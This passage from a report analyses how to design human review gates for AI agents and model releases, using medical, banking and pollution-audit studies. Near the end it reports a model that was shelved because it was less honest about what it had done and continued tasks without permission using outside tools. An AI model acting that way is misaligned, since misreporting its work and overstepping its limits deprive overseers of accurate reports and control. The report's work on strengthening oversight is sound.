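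Many gates require a reason only for refusing, often by oversight, and this makes reviewers more willing to approve. Requiring a reason for either decision removes that bias but leaves a reviewer's threshold where it would be if no reason were required. It may still improve her estimate of *p*, since she may have to read the file to write a sensible reason.

### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

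Viruses cause most colds and bronchitis, so antibiotics rarely help. Doctors often prescribe them anyway, partly because patients expect a prescription. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes three measures to reduce this prescribing.

When reasons were required, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for such an illness saw a short summary of the guideline and a box for her justification. The box offered no ready-made reasons, so she had to write her own. Other clinicians could read what she wrote in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the prescription, the box disappeared. The measure therefore raised *k*, and probably *a*, since a colleague could now see a poor decision before any harm came to the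 patient.

Another measure was a regular email comparing each doctor's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best-performing tenth of their peers. The email told doctors outside that tenth, "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." The researchers used the top performers as the standard because comparison with the average can backfire among people who are already better than average. The email made every inappropriate prescription hurt the doctor's pride, whether or not it harmed anyone.

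The remaining measure listed other treatments when the doctor entered the diagnosis. It lowered *f* by giving her something else to offer the patient.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. No single measure it tested had a statistically significant effect on antibiotic prescribing for illnesses that never warrant it. Such prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but it also fell among the four clinicians who received none of the measures. Clinicians may have improved because they knew that researchers were watching, or because they talked to colleagues in the other groups. The pilot was also too small to support firm conclusions. The 28 clinicians wrote only 46 such prescriptions during the trial year, and the estimate for required reasons is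 compatible with more than halving the odds of a prescription or with doubling them.

The larger trial covered 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. It assigned whole practices to the measures, so that doctors in different groups didn't work in the same practice. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more in practices where doctors had to give reasons than in the control group. Peer comparison also had a clear effect, but the list of alternatives did not.

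*Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a University of Southern California article by Hedt and Gersema, reports an advantage of 16 to 18 points over the control group. That seems to be the total fall in inappropriate prescribing, before subtracting the improvement in the control practices. The article also says that the two successful measures together prevented one inappropriate prescription for every eight patients. That is 12.5 points, close to the sum of 7.0 points for requiring reasons and 5.2 for peer comparison. An organisation that introduces such a measure at all of its gates at once could also mistake the total improvement for the measure's effect, because it would have no control group for comparison.

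In the prescribing study, software could recognise a doubtful prescription from the diagnosis alone, so only doctors who wrote one had to explain themselves, and the prescribing rate was itself a measure of error. Most AI gates lack this advantage. The approval rate at an AI gate doesn't measure error, so any ranking of reviewers should use their results on audited cases and planted errors, and count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

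### When the measures stopped

Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates at the end of the larger trial and twelve months later.

| Group | When the measures ended | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Required reasons | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The practices that had required reasons no longer differed detectably from the control group, while those with peer comparison still did. Hedt and Gersema report the researchers' explanation that peer comparison never depended on a prompt in the medical record, and that careful prescribing may have become part of how doctors saw themselves. The first point fits the formula, because *k* returns to zero once the box disappears, and a doctor who was only avoiding the box then has no reason to hold back.

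The effect of peer comparison also fades after the feedback stops. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, which covers 29 practices, doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before an education session and peer feedback, 23.0% while the feedback continued and 28.9% in the 14 months after it stopped, so about half of the improvement remained. That comparison had no control group, so some of the change may have had other causes.

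### Written reasons for accepting AI suggestions

The closest evidence about reviewing AI comes from a study of students, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to it. Four were deliberately flawed. For example, one cited invented references, and another recommended data unrelated to the student's question. The main comparison, with 129 students, was between those who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion and those who also had to justify each decision in writing.

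Students who wrote justifications accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by *d′*, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the others. If they had only been more willing to reject, they would have had to reject about 40% of the sound suggestions, instead of 14%, to catch as many flawed ones. We should expect this result from a rule that adds the same work to accepting and rejecting, and can help only by making people read.

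Even so, many of the justifications were superficial, and the students who wrote them accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Eight decisions are also far fewer than most reviewers make. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask students for 50 to 75 words on every AI output they use. At that length, a reviewer with 200 proposals a day would have to write at least 10,000 words, and would presumably start pasting the same reasons. An organisation should require reasons only for proposals that are severe or that an automated check has flagged, and search the stored reasons for repeated text.

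Reviewers can also avoid the box by relabeling the case. In the antibiotic pilot, a doctor could have recorded a cold as an illness that justifies antibiotics. The researchers looked for such a shift in diagnoses and found no sign of one. The equivalent at an AI gate would be a sudden rise in changes that developers classify as "low risk".

### Blocking an action until somebody makes an exception

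Requiring a response does not by itself make people think, and one click adds almost nothing to *k*. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a warning about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. In a trial with 1,963 clinicians, half saw a warning they had to answer and half saw one they could ignore. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the warnings that required an answer and 28% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

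The same team also tested a much stronger measure, which was to block orders. Warfarin is more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already telephoned doctors who ordered both. In a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, which began in August 2006, the calls continued for half of the clinicians, and the computer blocked the order for the other half. A doctor who needed the combination urgently had to ring the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

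Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases when the computer blocked it, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The share of orders they repeated was therefore about half as large, at 43% compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar describe blocked doctors as 88% less likely to repeat the order, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, although a difference remained at the end.

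After six months the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial. Two patients had waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Another had waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient had never received it as a preventive treatment. The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. But the blocked orders involved only 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had treatment delayed or missed. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it doubted whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

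Nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm, because Strom and Schinnar counted orders, and working out how many bleeds it prevented would have required another review of patients' records. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found that fewer than one in six reported what happened to patients. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 studies without randomisation, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials.

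The delay that makes refusing unpleasant for a reviewer can therefore harm someone else. A manager who dismisses every complaint about slow review as pressure to approve will set *D*, the harm of a wrong denial, too low. Suppose an agent is trying to restore a hospital's failed records system, and a wrong denial would do 500 units of harm instead of 20. If a wrong approval would do 1,000 units of harm, the organisation should refuse only when the chance that the action is bad exceeds 33%, not 2%.

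Blocking an action also encourages people to work around the block. Staff who work around electronic health record systems frequently put patients' safety at risk, according to *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022). If an AI agent is blocked from deleting a database, a programmer can type the command herself, and the gate will not record it. An organisation that blocks an action should name someone who can grant an exception at any hour, set a time limit for their decision, and check every month for legitimate work that the block delayed. The Pennsylvania researchers discovered the four delays only because their ethics board had insisted on monthly monitoring.

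### Why approving teaches a reviewer so little

Reviewers usually hear about their wrong denials and rarely about their wrong approvals. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 changes, of which 20 are bad, and refuses 30, including 10 of the bad ones. Colleagues object to 15 of her 20 wrong denials, while only one of her 10 wrong approvals is traced back to her. She will naturally conclude that she refuses too often, but with the usual illustrative harms, her wrong approvals did 10,000 units of harm and her wrong denials 400.

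A reviewer's own sense of how well she is doing won't correct this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people given a new screen for checking an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Telling a reviewer how her cases turned out corrects her estimate of *p* and, if others see the results too, raises *a*. The organisation has to store her name and the file she saw with every approval, so that whoever investigates a failure months later can return the case to her. To guard against hindsight bias, she should judge the old file again before learning what happened.

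Incidents alone would give the reviewer a distorted picture, since people tend to investigate dramatic failures. Reviewers already notice large errors more easily. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. They objected to 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29% of those wrong by two. The monthly audit sample can supply the less obvious mistakes. It should also include wrong denials, and give the total number of approvals alongside the bad ones, so that one alarming case doesn't lead the reviewer to refuse everything similar.

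There is little direct evidence for telling reviewers how their decisions turned out. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) covers 17 studies of measures to change doctors' decisions. Most changed a default or compared doctors with their peers. Only two made hidden information visible, one by showing doctors prices and the other by sending them a letter about a patient who had died.

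### Answering for the decision or for its outcome

An organisation can hold a reviewer accountable for how she makes decisions or for their outcomes. Holding her accountable for outcomes punishes her for bad luck. Suppose she approves 1,000 proposals, each with a 1% chance of being bad. All are within the organisation's 2% risk threshold, so approving them is right, yet about ten will end badly. If she is blamed for all ten, she can protect herself only by refusing proposals that the organisation wants her to approve. This defensive refusal becomes more likely as the organisation gets better at tracing bad outcomes to her approvals.

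Process accountability requires the reviewer to show that she looked at the right evidence and drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Like the random audits described earlier, it lets others judge her work without waiting for harm to surface. But she may produce a convincing record without doing the work. Planted errors can help detect this. If her notes are immaculate but she misses most of the planted errors, she is documenting reviews she hasn't properly done.

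The antibiotic trial tested a form of process accountability, since doctors had to defend their prescriptions regardless of how the patient fared. The Indian loan officers' penalty was a form of outcome accountability, and it raised their effort only when payment was immediate. These results favour judging the process where harm appears late, but the tasks and stakes differed too much for a reliable comparison. A better test would randomly assign reviewers at the same gate either to explain a sample of their decisions or to be held accountable for failures, and compare their catch rates and wrong denials.

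Accountability may also reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments that did and did not find this bias. Five experiments that found it used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing a task from their own work showed a much weaker bias in three studies and none in four others. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the difference, but the experts also knew more, so expertise could explain it equally well. Experts can still show the bias, as did the physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies.

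European law deals with only part of this. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act makes the company that supplies a high-risk system responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias. But the bias also has motivational and organisational causes, which the organisation using the system controls, and a warning in the supplier's manual changes neither *a* nor *f*.

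### The options side by side

| Remedy | Cost it changes | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for approving, visible to colleagues | Raises the effort of approving and the blame for a wrong approval | Inappropriate antibiotics fell 7.0 points more than in the control group, but the advantage disappeared after the measure ended | Copied reasons, or relabelling a case to avoid the box |
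| Written reason for either answer | Adds equal effort to both answers | Students accepted 41% of flawed AI suggestions instead of 65% | Superficial reasons |
| Compulsory click | Barely changes any cost | No benefit in a trial with 1,963 clinicians | Clicking without reading |
| Block with an exception route | Greatly raises the effort of approving | Repeated orders halved, but four patients' treatment went wrong | Workarounds and delays to urgent work |
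| Comparison with the best reviewers | Attaches a cost in pride to each known error | Reduced inappropriate antibiotics, and part of the effect lasted a year | Defensive refusal, if the ranking ignores wrong denials |
| Ready-made alternative to offer | Lowers denial friction | No clear effect in the larger antibiotic trial | The reviewer passes on the alternative unread |
| Returning outcomes | Corrects the estimate of *p* and improves traceability | Few direct tests | Overreaction to one dramatic case |
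| Accountability for the process | Brings blame forward and removes luck from it | Indirect, from the antibiotic trial | Careful records of careless reviews |

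## Making reviewers independent of those who want approval

None of the remedies so far requires the reviewer to be independent of the people who want her approval. An organisation can also give the decision to someone outside that group. Banks and environmental regulators have tried this, and their results show what independence can achieve and where it fails.

### A risk manager who takes the blame for defaults

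Many banks that pay loan officers by volume require a second employee, called a risk manager, to approve the riskier loans. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examines 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. The bank's risk managers earned a fixed salary, all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. When too many loans went bad, the bank blamed the risk managers, not the loan officers. In the earlier notation, *a* was high for the person with the final say. To prevent excessive refusals, risk managers informally committed to accepting a certain share of applications.

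They worked from the documents the officer had collected. They refused one file in which the rent from a flat was counted twice in the applicant's income. In a different file, a couple with fixed-term jobs and no deposit wanted to borrow €500,000. The risk manager asked for their CVs and approved the loan because their degrees and internships suggested that they would keep earning well.

The bank's software rated each customer from 1 (best) to 12. A risk manager had to approve any loan on the worse side of a fixed cut-off, which was based on this rating and on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Customers just either side of the cut-off are nearly alike, but only those on the worse side get the second review. Without that review, they should default slightly more often. If they default less often, the review is the likely reason, provided that nothing else changes at the cut-off.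 Berg checked with the bank's staff that they did not use the cut-off for pricing or any other purpose.

The bank moved the cut-off in May 2009, which allows a second comparison. The table covers loans worth 90 to 100% of the home's value and shows the share that defaulted within two years.

| Customer's rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Who decided from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | Loan officer alone |
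| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | Loan officer alone |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Risk manager |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Risk manager |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Risk manager |

Before May 2009, loan officers decided all these cases alone, and defaults rose steeply as ratings worsened. Afterwards, customers rated 6 defaulted less often than those rated 5. Defaults fell at every rating as the economy improved, but they fell more at ratings 6 to 8 (by 70 to 82%) than at rating 5 (by about half). Adjusted estimates from both methods suggest that the risk managers reduced the odds of default by roughly 60 to 70%.

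Loan officers could have avoided the second review by changing what they entered, as officers did in the European study of consumer loans. Berg therefore also classified each loan by the officer's first entries. The estimated effect at the cut-off fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but it became less certain. If risk managers made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least that large about 8% of the time.

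### Why few refusals were needed

The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. If they halved the default rate only by refusing the other 20%, those applicants would have had to default at three times the average rate. The risk managers would then have refused 60% of the applicants who were going to default, a *d′* of about 1.2. The Indian loan officers reached 0.4 at best. The files were different, but it seems unlikely that people reading documents in another office could identify future defaulters so well.

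The rest of the effect may come from loan officers who expect a sceptical reviewer, and so drop hopeless applications or sort out doubtful ones before submitting them. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He suggested that the Church rarely rejected candidates because the official's presence was enough to keep the candidates' supporters in line. Berg had little direct evidence that risk managers affect loan officers in this way, and he marked his figures on acceptance rates as work in progress.

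If he is right, a high approval rate can be a sign that the reviewer has changed what people propose. An organisation can test this with a cut-off of its own. For example, an automated check could score AI-written code changes for risk and send only those above a certain score to an independent reviewer. The difference in later faults between changes just above and just below that score measures everything the reviewer prevents, including the bad changes that developers fix before she sees them.

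Berg attributes the effect to the opposed incentives, but his comparison cannot separate them from the benefit of a second reader, because no group of loans went to a second reader who also gained from lending. He found about the same effect for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which counts against the idea that risk managers simply knew more. At the American bank with the volume bonus, defaults rose despite the branch managers' checks, so opposed incentives were not enough there. One possible reason is that a branch manager works alongside the officers whose loans she would have to refuse.

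### When the proposer supplies the evidence

An independent reviewer still depends on what others tell her. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A loan officer answered seven questions about the firm's management and prospects. Software combined the answers with the firm's accounts to produce a rating from 1 (worst) to 8, which the loan officer could override by giving reasons in a report. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve or correct the result. Credit officers' pay and promotion did not depend on lending volume.

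Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher when they needed approval, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. Credit officers removed some of this inflation, lowering the proposed ratings by 0.12 notches on average. They reversed about one override in six but barely corrected inflated answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this, because they inflated ratings mainly through the questions, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

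According to Brown and colleagues, officers inflate their ratings because they expect a reviewer to mark them down, much as a seller raises an asking price before bargaining. The figures would also fit a simpler explanation, that officers take more care over a rating when nobody else will check it. Either explanation implies that adding a reviewer made the proposals less honest, but the comparison was not randomised, and ratings of larger firms needed approval more often. At the one bank with many ratings that needed approval and many that didn't, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance once Brown and colleagues allowed for officers' experience.

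The corrections also seem to have added little. At the two banks with data on defaults, firms that loan officers had rated above the software's figures were less likely to default, so the loan officers' opinions contained useful information. The credit officers' corrections did not predict defaults. However, with only 161 defaults, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it could not count bad loans that loan officers decided not to propose.

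These results look like the opposite of Berg's, but the reviewers had different material. A risk manager can see that a rent payment appears twice, while a credit officer who reads that a firm's management is "above average" has to rely on the loan officer's judgment. Independence therefore helps most when reviewers can check the evidence themselves. In AI review, this means seeing the command and the files it affects instead of the agent's summary, or running some of the safety tests instead of reading the development team's account of them. An AI system trained on reviewers' answers might also learn which descriptions get approval, as the experienced loan officers did, so reviewers should not rely mainly on its descriptions.

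### Pollution auditors whom the polluter did not pay

The clearest evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The system already had safeguards. An auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for filing a false report.

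The safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost up to about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just inside the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

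In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that the auditor expects | 20% of readings, unannounced |
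| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |
| Readings that falsely report compliance | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under each system, so it did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported truthfully.

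The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the repeat measurements. Without those measurements, a factory could bribe even a well-paid, randomly assigned auditor to falsify the report. Some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, suggests that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

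An organisation can copy the easiest part immediately, by picking reviewers at random from those who know the work. On many software teams, the developer who wants a change approved also chooses who reviews it, and will tend to return to whoever approves quickly. Random selection removes this reward for being lenient. A low audit price is also a warning sign. If a company pays an outside tester for two days when the work needs two weeks, it is paying only for the tester's approval.

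### Who can refuse to release a model

An AI company about to release a model resembles a Gujarati factory under the old system, because it chooses, pays and can dismiss the people who assess its product. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees its decisions. Leaders have some reason to be cautious, because they would bear some of the blame for a disaster. But they also answer for revenue and competitive position, and a delay is certain to affect both.

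OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. According to a news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described a pause in training its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. It proposed common rules for all developers. Such rules would make it easier to refuse approval, because a refusal would no longer give rivals an advantage.

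Without common rules, competition can lower the standard reviewers apply. Fortune (2025) reported on a clause in OpenAI's framework under which the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is understandable because a company's own caution protects the public less once a similarly dangerous system is on the market. But reviewers at a company with this rule know that the least careful competitor can weaken their grounds for refusing approval.

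In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was less honest than the previous one about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

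This refusal proves that test results can stop a launch a few weeks before its date, even at a company with much to lose from delay. But it is weak evidence about what share of unsafe models the company would catch. Suppose a strict company refuses nine in ten unsafe models and a lax one four in ten. Someone who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it is strict from 50% to 69% after seeing it refuse one unsafe model. To learn more, outsiders would need to know about the models the company approved and whether anyone had objected to them.

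The circumstances also favoured refusal. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions annoys paying customers, so releasing it would soon have hurt OpenAI. The decision followed a summer of widely reported incidents, and in August OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that recent events underscored the growing risks. The company also expected its next models to be even more capable, which made this one easier to give up. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers people other than its customers.

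OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation. Such a document makes a decision easier to examine later. But if the team that wants to proceed writes it, the reviewer is in the same position as the Swiss credit officers unless she can choose some of the tests and see the raw results.

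Outside assessors can help. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. With access to the company's internal data, it concluded that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. A reviewer employed by Anthropic might have found that conclusion harder to publish. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was also not deciding on a release, so it could contradict the company but not refuse approval.

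### What raising a concern may cost

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

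The public record doesn't settle which account is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But an ambiguous dismissal can affect the remaining reviewers even if the company's reasons were sound, because they will act on what they believe about the risk to themselves. In the worked example, the reviewer's expected penalty for a wrong approval is 8 units, and refusing brings her 2 units of friction. If losing her job would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and she thinks refusing carries even a 1% chance of dismissal, her expected loss from refusing rises from 2 units to 12. That is more than the 8 units she expects to lose from a wrong approval, so she does best to approve everything.

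An employer can reduce reviewers' fear of being dismissed for refusing approval by writing down, before any dispute arises, what they may tell outside assessors. It can also require that any dismissal be agreed to by someone other than the managers whose projects they review, such as a board committee. The employer can still dismiss a reviewer who leaks secrets, and everyone else can more easily see that the dismissal was not for refusing approval.

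### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with some of these conditions. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit assessment, so that the people overseeing each system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

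Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation that relies on these duties should check the dates in the current text.

Neither article mentions how the overseer is paid, what speed targets she works to, or who can dismiss her, though they do address her authority. For remote biometric identification systems, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require them to have different interests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further for a comparable role, the data protection officer. A company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, and the officer reports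 directly to the highest level of management. The AI Act gives overseers no equivalent protection. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories, and separate rules cover the release of general-purpose models, so these two articles would not apply at many of the gates in this report.

### Checking a reviewer's independence

Independence fails most quietly when somebody overrules the reviewer and the log keeps only the final answer. Suppose that she refuses eight of ten bad proposals, and that her managers, who want the work to go ahead, reverse a quarter of all refusals regardless of merit. Only six bad proposals stay blocked, and an auditor who sees only the final answers will conclude that she missed four. Somebody who sets up or inspects a review gate can ask:

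1. **Who appoints the reviewer?** It should not be the team that made the proposal. Where several people are qualified, choose by lot.
2. **Who pays her, and does the fee cover the work?** The money should come from a budget that the proposing team does not control, and should not depend on her answer.
3. **Who can remove her?** If her line manager also needs the approval, removal should need the consent of someone who does not.
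4. **Who collects her evidence?** She should be able to see the original material and repeat some of the tests.
5. **Who can overrule a refusal?** Name one person or body in advance. If the reviewer works for a company's leadership, she should be able to take her objection to the board.
6. **Does the organisation record each overruling?** The record should contain her reasons, the name of the person who overruled her and that person's reasons. Auditors should later rejudge these cases along with the ordinary approvals, and charge any wrong approval to whoever made the final decision.
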